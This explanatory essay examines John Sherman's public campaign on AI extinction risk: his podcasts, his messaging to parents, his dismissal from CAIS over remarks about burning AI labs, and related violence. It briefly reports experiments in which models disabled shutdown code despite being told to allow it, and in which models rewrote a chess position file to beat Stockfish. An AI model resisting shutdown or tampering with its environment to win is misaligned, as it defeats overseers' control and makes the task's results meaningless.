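# John Sherman's approach to explaining AI extinction risk to the general public

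## Why Sherman takes AI extinction risk to the public first

John Sherman is a former television reporter from Baltimore, Maryland, who campaigns to make ordinary people aware that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Since October 2023 he has hosted For Humanity, an interview podcast on that subject, and he now runs The AI Risk Network, a group of podcasts and videos that includes it. Most organisations that worry about the same danger have focused on researchers, officials and AI companies. Sherman instead wants families to talk about it at the kitchen table, because he expects their alarm to force changes that expert advice has not produced.

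Sherman made his name at WBAL-TV, a Baltimore station, by investigating pollution around the Chesapeake Bay. One investigation began with a citizen's tip about a sewage plant in Centreville, Maryland, which was leaking up to hundreds of thousands of gallons of untreated waste. Falsified plant documents hid the leak from the public, according to *Chesapeake Bay Pollution Investigation*, the Peabody Awards' summary of the work that won him a 2004 Peabody, a leading American broadcasting prize. Another resident's tip led to a 15-part series in 2005 on New Earth Services, a composting company whose unpermitted lagoons polluted groundwater. That series won a duPont Award, as TVWeek reported in *WBAL-TV, Baltimore* (2007), and the state eventually shut the company down. Sherman told TVWeek that "we exposed it, and finally the government stepped up." His plan for AI follows much the same sequence,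 with public exposure first and government action after.

After working in television, Sherman founded a production company, Storyfarm. In March 2023 he read a Time magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had worked on AI safety for more than twenty years. He told a friend who profiled him for Brockel Press that the article changed his outlook on the future more than he had thought possible. The first episode of his podcast For Humanity, "Please Look Up", came out on 30 October 2023. In *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, The AI Risk Network's catalogue of the show's notes, Sherman says the podcast is for "regular people" with no technical background and is neither journalism nor opinion. By 2024 he had settled on describing it as "a long form public service announcement".

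The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, hired Sherman in 2025 to lead its public engagement and later dismissed him. That summer he expanded the podcast into The AI Risk Network, which he funds through GuardRailNow, a Baltimore nonprofit. Its other shows include *Warning Shots*, a weekly news recap that he hosts with Liron Shapira and Michael Zafiris, and *Last Laugh*, in which comedians address AI risk.

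### The danger he describes

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. No one has shown how to make such a system keep to human goals (the alignment problem), and no one can fully read what goes on inside today's models (the interpretability problem). Sherman devoted his second and third episodes to these two problems. Extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans, follows from them because people might have no way to stop a system that outthinks them, pursues something they did not intend and resists correction. In a 2026 interview on The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, described a small-scale example of such resistance. Models were given mathematics problems on a virtual computer, then a notice that the machine would shut down. They found the shutdown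 code and disabled it. Some still did so a meaningful share of the time after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Sherman relies for authority on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023. Its signatories call for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of companies building AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement is useful to Sherman because listeners don't need to trust him when people building AI have signed it themselves.

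But the sentence gives no probability or date, and Sherman supplies both. His programme notes from December 2023 say that "the makers of AI" admit their work could kill everyone in as little as two years. In September 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe at 75%, and in April 2026 he put it at 75 to 80% within two to five years. Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The signatures show that serious people think extinction is possible, but they do not establish the timetable that gives Sherman's message much of its urgency.

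### From awareness to restraint

The plan itself is short. In an appeal to donors on the funding site Manifund, The AI Risk Network promised to educate millions of people and so to "build the pressure needed for real safety regulations and guardrails". Four claims sit inside that promise:

- The public has not been told about the danger.
- People who are told will object.
- Their objection will press lawmakers to act.
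- Lawmakers can restrain AI companies.

Sherman needs all four, and he has more to offer for some of them than for others.

Sherman blames the public's ignorance of AI extinction risk on where the discussion has taken place. The AI Risk Network complains that the conversation is stuck in small circles in Silicon Valley and academia, and presents its Baltimore base as an escape from the "bubbles" of San Francisco, Washington and London. In the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, Sherman called the conversation "hidden from the public". The history partly supports this view. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade into persuading elite institutions that the risk was serious, and that safety groups turned to popular video only recently. When Sherman explained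 the extinction argument in May 2026 to Elena Schlossberg, who had fought data centres in northern Virginia for twelve years, she had not heard anyone lay it out that way before.

But "hidden" is too strong, because Sherman found the argument in a mass-market magazine and bases his case on what AI executives have said publicly. It would be more accurate to say that few people have had the argument explained in a way that would hold their attention. Even that may be becoming less true. When Sherman interviewed the documentary director Daniel Roher in April 2026, they discussed why most people already grasp the risk, with polls showing roughly 80% agreement, yet feel powerless to do anything about it. If that account is right, lack of information is no longer the main problem.

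Polls have for some time supported the expectation that informed people will object. In October 2024 Sherman asked Holly Elmore, founder of the American branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, why the movement to stop superintelligence was so small when polls showed that 60 to 80% of the public opposed building it. They attributed this to the movement's origins. That fits the history of the donors, whose money trained people to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Such people have careers to protect and no particular reason to recruit their neighbours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, expressed a related worry to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that many in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

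A less comfortable explanation is that opposition is widespread but weak. A person can tell a pollster that nobody should build superintelligence and not think about it again for a year. Political influence depends on salience, meaning how much people care about an issue compared with their other concerns. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. Some people also hear the argument and don't accept it. Hank Green, a science presenter with a very large YouTube following, made a paid video with the safety group ControlAI and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the case for extinction risk. He told the newspaper that he takes these views seriously but still leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill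 us.

Elmore and Sherman's elite-origins explanation and the shallow-opposition explanation lead to different predictions. If elite origins were the whole problem, a group that recruits ordinary volunteers, as PauseAI does, should attract many of them. But at PauseAI's gathering in Brussels in March 2026, about seventeen months after the Elmore episode, Sherman was still asking why 80% support had brought out almost nobody, and The AI Risk Network summarized his view of the movement's efforts as "Nothing is working." This counts against the elite-origins explanation, though not decisively, since a volunteer movement may need longer than that to grow.

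Sherman's own remedy, a year before Brussels, was to ask for funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had asked to have its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, on the show to promote a campaign called Keep The Future Human. In the episode, published on 26 March 2025, Sherman brought up the more than $650 million in cryptocurrency that the institute had received from one donor in 2021, and asked what it was waiting for. He then asked Aguirre for $10 million for media projects that he would direct himself. He was convinced that with that sum he could make AI extinction risk dinner-table conversation on every street in America within six months, and he had a plan ready to start within 24 hours of an award.

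The sum was less than 2% of the 2021 donation, but large for public communication in this field. Spread over six months, it comes to about $1.7 million a month, while the media accelerator that the institute launched that same year planned to spend $100,000 a month across many creators. The larger difficulty is that "dinner-table conversation", which the money was supposed to buy, has no obvious measure, and a family can discuss extinction over dinner without doing anything about it afterward. The Aguirre pitch was based on the idea that attention was scarce. By the time he spoke to Roher a year later, Sherman thought the scarce thing was a sense of agency, which a media budget less obviously supplies.

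He has since looked for that sense of agency in local fights over data centres. He argued to Ladish that when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops a project by one of the largest companies on earth, it becomes harder to believe that the public is powerless. Schlossberg's coalition fought Amazon and the utility Dominion Energy for four years over who should pay for a transmission line, lost the first round and eventually won. Sherman needs to know whether people will put in four years over a danger they have never seen, but he can't learn that from the data-centre campaigns, because Schlossberg's neighbours organised over land and electricity bills.

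Sherman's years in television help him most with turning public anger into political action, but this is also where the comparison with AI is most likely to mislead. New Earth Services had broken existing state and federal laws on permits and water pollution. Its neighbours had trouble with their wells, and the state had the power to close it, so Sherman's reporting only had to push the state to act. To restrain superintelligence, legislators would first have to write most of the rules, for a harm that nobody has yet suffered, while the industry lobbies against them. Philip Trippenbach, strategy director at Seismic, told Sherman in March 2026 that public demand drives policy. In the same conversation, they discussed what $400,000 a day in technology lobbying means for the movement.

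Some politicians do want public pressure. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the most advanced AI systems, discussed with Sherman in October 2025 why the public must speak up now. Two months later Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, told Sherman that Congress is structurally incapable of responding fast enough. Events in Washington have so far fit Foster's description better. In 2026 Common Dreams quoted Eric Michael Garcia, Washington bureau chief of The Independent, who was aghast that Congress had held "almost zero hearings" on the threat from AI to national security, privacy and employment. Sherman can answer that the public has not yet pushed hard enough, which may be true. But he has never said how much pressure would be enough, so no amount of congressional inaction could count against his approach.

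Sherman has at least partly changed his mind about the power of law over AI companies. In January 2026 he interviewed Peter Sparber, who had helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation and thinks AI companies are using the same methods. In The AI Risk Network's *Why Laws, Treaties, and Regulations Won't Save Us from AI* (2026), Sparber argues that powerful industries delay enforcement and co-opt their regulators, that public outrage rarely turns into effective policy, and that the only effective strategy is to make unsafe AI bad for business. He proposes doing this through liability, investors, local resistance and third-party standards. By March Sherman was arguing in Brussels that laws and treaties alone would not save anyone, and he described the winning outcome in Sparber's terms.

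This is a substantial revision. In the Manifund appeal, public pressure was meant to lead to regulation. In the newer version, it is meant to influence corporate boards, insurers, investors and county planning meetings, with Congress as one target among several. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that pessimism about law tends to come from people who are not lawyers and who look only at the United States, and this objection could be raised against the revision. The European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws governing AI in the past few years. The post adds that companies care about class actions and real punishment. This points to a weakness in Sparber's position, because liability has to be established by legislation or in court. The AI laws already passed do not prove that any of them would stop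 a company from building superintelligence, but Sherman's business-first plan still needs legislators and judges.

### Sherman and the insiders

Sherman also works with insiders. In December 2024 he travelled to Washington with Felix De Simone and Louis Berman of PauseAI to lobby House and Senate staff for AI regulation, and The AI Risk Network described the people they met as having "the power to make real change". He has continued to invite legislators and safety researchers onto the show, and he took a job at CAIS, which conducts research and advises on policy. He complains that the movement talked to insiders and hardly anyone else, and he ranks persuading insiders second to persuading the public.

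Sherman's decision to put the public before politicians is open to challenge, and the most awkward evidence comes from ControlAI, a group that shares his fears. With a team of three, it talked to parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred, from different parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, takes this as evidence that the extinction argument suits direct work with politicians but is the wrong one for building public pressure, which is nearly the reverse of Sherman's approach. However, a public endorsement carries much less political risk for a parliamentarian than a vote to halt a powerful industry. Sherman's order of work makes sense if politicians who already agree with him will not cast that vote until their constituents insist on it.

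## How he speaks to parents and other non-specialists

### Plain words

The notes to Sherman's first episode open with the question "How bout we choose not to just all die?", and he has spoken in much the same way since. The AI Risk Network's catalogue shows that for the second episode he explained the alignment problem by saying that AI's makers have no clue how to match it to human values, "stuff like, don't kill humans". For the third he described today's models as black boxes and said no one has any clue how they work inside. Listeners need no technical background to follow either explanation, and the first is roughly what a researcher would say. The black-box explanation was an overstatement then and is a greater one now. Jeffrey Ladish told him in 2026 that researchers can now detect a model considering whether it is being tested, even when it does not write this down.

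Sherman treats the word "extinction" the same way. In the Center for AI Safety's announcement of his job there, he said that extinction from AI was "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", not something academic or remote. This translation is mostly accurate, since the death of all humans would include the listener's family, and people can easily hear "humanity" without thinking of anyone in particular. But "slaughtered" suggests an intent to kill, which the argument for extinction risk doesn't require.

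In May 2026 Sherman explained the whole case to a newcomer, the Virginia data-centre campaigner Elena Schlossberg, in his interview with her. He told her that AI companies themselves warn of extinction, that prominent scientists share the worry, and that developers admit they neither fully understand nor control what they make. He then argued that something designed to learn and explore, and vastly more intelligent than its overseers, would not stay inside its guardrails. He had made the same point to the director Daniel Roher a few weeks earlier, asking why a system a million times smarter than us would tolerate our control. Roher replied that such a system might equally become a benevolent guide.

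Roher's reply is fair, because Sherman's question depends on how a curious human would feel under supervision. Schlossberg resisted at a similar point. She has a background as a school counsellor, and her definition of intelligence includes self-awareness, which she does not think current models have. She could still imagine AI bringing about "the end of mankind" through errors at great scale and speed, and compared this to the film WarGames, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. A chess experiment avoids this difficulty. Ladish described it on the show about a month later, according to The AI Risk Network. His team set models to play Stockfish, a far stronger chess program, and the models found the file that recorded the position and rewrote it so that they were winning. A parent can follow this on first hearing, and the example works whether or not the model is curious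 or aware of anything.

### Mothers and the question of consent

For Humanity relied on specialists for its first six weeks. The third episode drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The next two were an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, in which he and Sherman discussed why average people weren't more upset about AI extinction risk and how to talk to children about it. The seventh episode, the 53-minute "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk", came out on 14 December 2023 and featured average people themselves.

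Sherman's notes for it begin by telling listeners that they have heard all the tech experts, and ask what "regular moms" think about AI and human extinction. He then accuses "30-something tech dudes" of believing they have "our authorization to toy with killing our children", and the children's future children as well, and says, "They do not have this authorization." After this, he invites people to watch and find out what mothers think.

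Judging from that pitch, Sherman had reached his conclusion before the mothers spoke and wanted them to support it. He still chose them well, because a mother knows whether anyone asked her before putting her child at risk, even though she has no special knowledge of whether people could control a superintelligence.

The argument about consent does not need the insult or the image of dead children. AI developers accept that their work could kill everyone. Nobody may impose such a danger on other people, or on their children, without permission. No one has given permission, so the developers have no right to continue. The argument also does not depend on Sherman's own estimate of 75% or more. The notes to his 2025 interview with Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember, mention researchers who put the chance of extinction at up to 10%, and a parent who would refuse a 75% risk to a child would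 presumably refuse a 10% risk too.

Sherman needs to defend the step about permission more than he does. People impose a small risk of death on strangers whenever they drive, and airlines don't ask permission from the families under a flight path. Societies let legislatures and regulators decide which of these risks to accept. Sherman could answer that extinction is different because nobody can move away from it or be compensated afterwards, and that no legislature has voted to accept it. I see no fault in that answer, but it changes the conclusion.

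The consent argument can show that AI companies should not decide alone whether to go ahead with advanced AI, but not that the answer must be no. The public might choose to go ahead, perhaps because parents of sick children want the medicines it could bring. In the hiring announcement, Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said that the public should "have a say in the matter", while Sherman went further and said "This needs to stop".

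A developer who denies the danger can also reject the argument's first step, and the mothers cannot answer him because the dispute is then about the technology.

The emotional appeal can make a listener grasp how much there is to lose, but it isn't evidence of how likely the loss is. A parent would feel the same horror at the thought of an asteroid strike whether or not an asteroid was coming. The notes to the "Moms" episode mix the emotional appeal with the argument about the risk, so a listener could easily think the loss is more likely than the argument supports.

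By 2026 The AI Risk Network had a version of the consent argument that didn't mention children, though its logic was the same as in 2023. In its write-up of the Ladish interview, the network complained that a handful of companies are taking on enormous risk for everyone else, and that "almost no one signed up for it". According to the network's summary, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation had discussed with Sherman that March why an appeal to fairness might move people more than a warning that everyone will die. If he is right, which only audience tests could show, consent is the more persuasive half of the "Moms" pitch.

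Sherman returned to the subject of families several times. In September 2024 he talked to Mike Brooks, a psychologist who specialises in children and technology, about parenting, screens and how people cope with an unknown future. In January 2025 his guest was Tara Steele, director of the Safe AI For Children Alliance, who works on dangers such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and also fears extinction. These conversations went somewhat beyond the show's promise to deal "solely" with human extinction, but they introduced parents to the subject through things they already worried about.

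In April 2025 Sherman interviewed Dylan Pothier, a seventh grader and award-winning student author who was worried about AI, along with Dylan's mother, Bridget, and his teacher, Renee DiPietro. Adults had spoken for children in many earlier episodes, but Dylan spoke for himself. His fear is evidence of how the subject affects a thoughtful twelve- or thirteen-year-old, not evidence about AI. Sherman had a parent's permission, since Dylan's mother took part. But he also wants families to discuss extinction at the kitchen table, where some of the children will be much younger, and he doesn't have every family's permission for that.

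### A reporter's credentials

Sherman's podcast, For Humanity, draws on his work in both journalism and advertising. In June 2026, its description still listed him as a Peabody, duPont-Columbia and multi-Emmy winner. His friend's profile, Brockel Press' *John Sherman literally everyone on Earth will die that's what he wrote* (2023), has a longer list that includes 16 Addys, which are advertising awards.

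In his standard notes, Sherman says the show is neither journalism nor opinion. He writes that it only puts known facts side by side and stresses their "unthinkable probable outcome", by which he means the end of all life on earth. Heads of AI companies did sign a statement about extinction, but the claim that extinction is the probable outcome is Sherman's own judgement. By presenting it alongside facts, he avoids having to defend it as an opinion. His later label, a public service announcement, has a similar effect, because people associate such announcements with seat belts and smoking, where hardly anyone still disputes the facts.

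Sherman has promised listeners "heroes and villains" since 2023, but he can't get them from facts alone. His sixth episode replayed highlights of the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI threatens human extinction. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Sherman called the first pair "Team Save Us" and the second "Team Kill Us". But LeCun and Mitchell doubted the danger, and if they are right, nobody needs saving from it. The labels turn a disagreement about facts into one about whose side people are on. To his credit, Sherman told his audience that the names were his own and that the debate used pro and con, and he linked to the organisers and all four speakers.

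Elsewhere, Sherman kept some of a reporter's habits. He and Yampolskiy discussed whether researchers who fear extinction might be wrong. He gave a long interview to Jad Tarifi, who once led a generative AI team at Google and wants to see trillions of robots running on advanced AI by 2035. In 2025 he interviewed the parents of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had died the previous year. He sided with them in the episode's title, "Justice For Suchir", but the notes also include the authorities' ruling that the death was a suicide, which they reaffirmed after the parents contested it.

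He took less care over the claim that AI's makers "openly admit" their work could kill all humans in as soon as two years. The notes to the first episode, on 30 October 2023, gave the figure as "2-10 years", and Sherman gave Brockel Press the same range. The trailer for the third episode, two weeks later, dropped the ten-year figure, though the show's general description still had the full range in 2026. None of these versions names a maker who had admitted this.

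The heads of AI companies who signed the CAIS statement gave no date. The two-year figure may come from Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister, not building AI. He told an interviewer that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years, which falls short of extinction, as reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He later said that headlines based on the interview did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who does build AI, gave American senators a similar date that July. But The Washington Times (2023) reported him as warning that AI might fill in the missing pieces for biological weapons within two to three years, which is a grave danger but not the same as extinction.

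AI makers have spoken of extinction without giving a date, and one of them has given a date for something else. Unless Sherman can name a maker who attached that date to extinction, he should drop the two-year figure. He would lose little, since the signatures are striking without it.

Even with a source, the sentence would be weaker than it sounds. "Could" and "in as soon as" two years give only a possibility and an earliest date, so the sentence would be true even if the chance were one in a thousand and the most likely date were 2060. A forecast gives the probability of an event by a certain year, so people can check a series of forecasts against what happens. The two years from November 2023 ended in November 2025, but this does not refute Sherman, because the sentence was not a prediction. Still, anyone who read it in the "Moms" notes, just after the words "probable outcome", could reasonably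 have taken it for a deadline.

### The case for a calmer voice

Sherman's former employer, the Center for AI Safety, agrees with him about jargon. Its guide *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends "human extinction" over "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" over "AI alignment". It reduces the case to two ideas: many experts believe we will soon create AIs far smarter than humans, and there is a good chance we won't be able to control them. The guide also suggests telling the story of how one became concerned. Sherman does this by talking about the Time article that alarmed him, and he and another host compared how they first encountered the risk in Consistently Candid's *John Sherman on the psychological experience of learning about x-risk*.

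Sherman's tone differs from what two guides recommend. The shorter one, the Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, recommends speaking "calmly and clearly" and without scare tactics. The longer one advises people to avoid hyperbole, admit uncertainty, and start from real incidents such as deepfake frauds that fooled executives. Yet CAIS put Sherman's "slaughtered" in its own press release, so it evidently did not hold its national spokesman to the same standard, and it dismissed him over other remarks. Sherman could also point out that the guide warns against scaremongering "for the sake of it", and that someone who thinks catastrophe is likely has a better reason to frighten people.

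The guides are for conversations, and their first rule is to listen. A podcaster can listen to a guest, but not to his audience before he speaks. Sherman asked Schlossberg how it would go if he came to one of her data-centre meetings and asked for ten minutes to talk about extinction. She replied that when people in the business hear the full picture, their eyes open. She had also described a route to catastrophe that she already found believable, as one would expect from the CAIS advice.

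CAIS and Sherman also offer different kinds of hope. The CAIS guides mention government testing of AI models, international safety institutes and engineers working on safeguards. Sherman's hope is more personal. In 2024 he closed episodes with a "celebration of life" and held Thursday-night video meetings for listeners. He told Roher that, despite his pessimism, he was in the best mental state of his life and felt more appreciative on walks around Baltimore's harbour. This may help people live with the belief that they are in danger, though it gives them no reason to think the danger will shrink. Listeners who hear the CAIS message, by contrast, may leave the problem to engineers and governments.

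### Comedy, news and family safety

With The AI Risk Network, Sherman began to divide his audience among several shows. CAIS had said in its hiring announcement that he would try humour and parental instinct, and the new shows use both. According to The AI Risk Network's appeal for donations, the comedians on *Last Laugh*, which Sherman hosts, are meant to break through denial. Jokes can keep people listening to a subject they would otherwise avoid, but they can also make it easier for people not to take the subject seriously.

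*Warning Shots*, the weekly news programme, takes its name from a term in AI safety for a smaller disaster that alerts people in time to prevent a larger one. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Sherman in October 2025 that the head of a major AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale accident as his best hope for a good future. The weekly format gives the hosts a regular reason to discuss extinction, but it also creates a temptation to treat each bad story as a step towards it. Another show, *Am I?*, follows research into whether AI systems might be conscious and has less to do with extinction.

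*Unsafe Mode*, for "moms and dads", is the successor to the 2023 episode, but Sherman planned it very differently. He would be executive producer, and parents would host. The AI Risk Network's volunteer notice, *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, asked for a parent "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk" who could speak "clearly, calmly, and honestly", which is close to the manner CAIS recommends. The hour-long conversations would take place every other week and start from deepfakes, social media, and the future of school and work.

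The donor appeal promises "practical safety steps for families", and such steps exist for some of these subjects, such as keeping a child's photographs off the internet. But no household precaution would protect a child from a superintelligence, so the hosts will at some point have to ask parents for something else, such as calling their member of Congress.

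## His dismissal from the Center for AI Safety and the dispute over angry language

Around May 2025 the Center for AI Safety made Sherman its Director of Public Engagement and national spokesperson. His job was to give interviews on television, radio and podcasts, start new shows, and run campaigns using video advertisements, influencers and local community groups. "It's time to get loud," he said in the center's announcement.

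CAIS had recently hired Sherman when clips from his podcast began to circulate online. In one, he talked about people going to AI laboratories and destroying them. CAIS dismissed him, and Liron Shapira, who hosts *Warning Shots* with him, announced the dismissal on Twitter. According to one reader's summary of Shapira's post, Sherman lost his job for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the risk was.

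It is unclear who compiled the clips. CAIS tweeted about the dismissal, and one reader of the tweet saw two possible explanations. Either CAIS was bowing to public pressure, or it hadn't known that Sherman said such things and thought them serious enough to dismiss him. The second would not reflect well on CAIS, since his show had been public for about 18 months and CAIS had praised it when hiring him. No public account by Sherman of his dismissal has been found.

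### What he said about the laboratories

The technology investor Garry Tan, who blames warnings of extinction for violence against AI companies, quotes part of the remark in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. He writes that a video shows the national spokesperson of CAIS saying people should "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down." The words "people should" are Tan's, so the quotation alone doesn't show whether the spokesperson was calling for arson.

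Sherman could have been predicting that informed people would burn down the laboratories, endorsing it by saying they would be right to, or calling on his listeners to do it. The words Tan quotes would fit after either "would" or "should", so they don't show whether Sherman was predicting or endorsing. Shapira's account has "would" and Tan's has "should", and neither man is neutral. One of Sherman's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum also had "should", and added that Sherman wanted laboratory employees jailed for attempted murder. Jailing people is a matter for courts rather than mobs, but someone who regards the staff as attempted murderers may find it easier to excuse force against them.

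The third reading has the least support. In the quoted words, Sherman names no particular laboratory or time, and neither Shapira nor Tan describes him telling his listeners to do anything. The evidence supports saying that he talked about arson against AI laboratories, but not that he called for it. Tan also gives the impression that Sherman was speaking for CAIS, although the clips came from Sherman's own show. Tan doesn't mention that CAIS dismissed him.

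Shapira has defended other people in the movement against accusations of promoting violence. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, he debated whether Eliezer Yudkowsky had used violent rhetoric in the Time article that first alarmed Sherman, which discussed being willing to destroy a rogue data centre. Shapira argued that those who warn of extinction are not calling for "lawless violence", and that any strictly enforced treaty needs force behind it. His argument is a reasonable defence of a government enforcing a treaty, but it doesn't apply to a crowd burning down a laboratory.

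Even if Sherman was only making a prediction, CAIS had reason to worry. It had hired him to make the public understand the risk, and he apparently thought that the public would burn down laboratories if it did.

The prediction also looks wrong. The people who know the extinction argument best include the scientists who signed the CAIS statement, PauseAI's volunteers and many employees of AI companies, and hardly any of them have attacked a laboratory. Sherman himself complained in Brussels that almost nobody had turned out. Most people who accept that AI could kill everyone have so far taken very little action, whether peaceful or violent.

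### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

The dismissal started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people who work on AI risk post. Sherman's defenders thought CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign and punished him for an honest prediction. One of them argued that the dismissal was wrong in principle and also bad public relations, because it suggested the campaigners had a point. Another said that listening to the podcast had not made them more violent, and that such thoughts were reasonable given the stakes Sherman described.

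The same defender compared the case to that of someone campaigning against privately owned nuclear weapons. The campaigner says that if a weapon must go off by accident, a small explosion would be better than a chain reaction, and opponents then circulate a clip in which he seems to wish for a small explosion. Clips can mislead in this way, but the comparison assumes that Sherman's full remark was innocent, which is the point in dispute.

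One critic replied that a public speaker addresses everyone who is listening, including people who are impressionable, unwell or already inclined to violence, and said the remarks came "perilously close" to incitement. A defender cited *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the 1969 case in which the US Supreme Court held that the state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The defender said Sherman's remark contained no call for violence.

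The defender was probably right about the law, but the critic had not accused Sherman of breaking it. *Brandenburg* limits what a government may punish. It doesn't determine what an employer should accept from its spokesman, and it can't support the defender's further claim that Sherman has no moral responsibility for what a listener does.

The defender who felt no more violent after listening does not answer the critic either, because the critic is worried about a very rare listener who could kill someone. Sherman gained little by taking even a small risk of that. He could have made his point about the danger just as strongly by saying that people would be furious if they understood, or that they would fill the streets.

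Other forum users cared less about whether the remark was right than about who employed Sherman. One thought people should say the kind of thing he said, but perhaps from a different organisation, since one that wants to pass laws needs allies. Another thought CAIS and the Future of Life Institute were perhaps the only two groups that pushed for AI legislation, spoke openly about extinction and were still respectable enough for large donors. This user nevertheless guessed that the dismissal was a mistake.

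The need for allies is the best argument for CAIS's decision, because it holds however people interpret the remark. A legislator's staff would not ask whether Sherman had said "would" or "should". But it doesn't address the critic's concern about unstable listeners, who would hear the same words if Sherman said them on his own show.

### Sam Kirchner and the attack on Altman's home

The forum argument was still going on in November 2025, when the critics' concern became much less hypothetical. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that on 21 November OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside after an apparent threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI identified him as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, and said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to money and had renounced nonviolence. Kirchner disappeared and was still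 missing in April 2026, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

Sherman had interviewed Kirchner in October 2024 for an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI". Kirchner told him that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone is going to be dead soon. Two months later Sherman released *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a documentary made with Stop AI, which drew about 60,000 views. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of extinction warnings, describes both in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. She reports that Sherman deleted the interview after Kirchner disappeared and the film is no longer on YouTube or podcast platforms.

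Sherman also appealed to Kirchner in public. "Sam, do not do anything violent. Please. You know this is not the way," he wrote. He added that violence would "fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement."

This is Sherman's clearest known statement against violence since he left CAIS. It can't show what he meant by the earlier remark, but it makes it harder to believe that he wants anyone to attack a laboratory.

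Most of the appeal is about consequences. Tan has criticised Yudkowsky for rejecting violence because it would not work rather than because it is wrong, and someone could say the same of Sherman. But Sherman was writing to a man who thought OpenAI was about to kill everyone he loved. He might accept that violence is usually wrong and still make an exception for himself, so telling him that violence would fail was sensible. The LessWrong post *You can't trust violence* makes a fuller argument from consequences, saying that terrorism would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a security matter, which would make public oversight and international agreement harder.

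On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Federal authorities charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and arson, and allege that after the attack he tried to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). Police found a manifesto warning of human extinction from AI.

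No available evidence links Moreno-Gama to Sherman. Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI says that none of them explicitly called for violence and that he was never a member, but Tan calls him a member and says he held six community roles there. He also joined Stop AI's online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Tan reports that he recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The podcast that interviewed him before the attack was *The Last Invention*, according to Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Sherman appears in Goldman's report only because Weiss-Blatt pointed her to his film, in which he interviews Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch.

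The amount of violence is also hard to establish. Axios found no clear trend, and *You can't trust violence* treats the attack on Altman's home as the first violent incident in the name of AI safety that its author knew of. The critic on the forum had already counted up to six killings by people from the movement's fringes, but granted that these people probably had several other risk factors. Four days before the Altman attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The note had nothing to do with extinction, but Sherman should take it seriously because he now looks to local fights over data centres to give his audience the sense of power it lacks.

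There have been too few cases to measure how much extinction warnings add to the risk of violence. Weiss-Blatt thinks they can radicalise young, anxious people even when the speaker never mentions force. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks that ignoring people's concerns can also push a few of them towards violence. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of protest groups. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people an alternative to violence.

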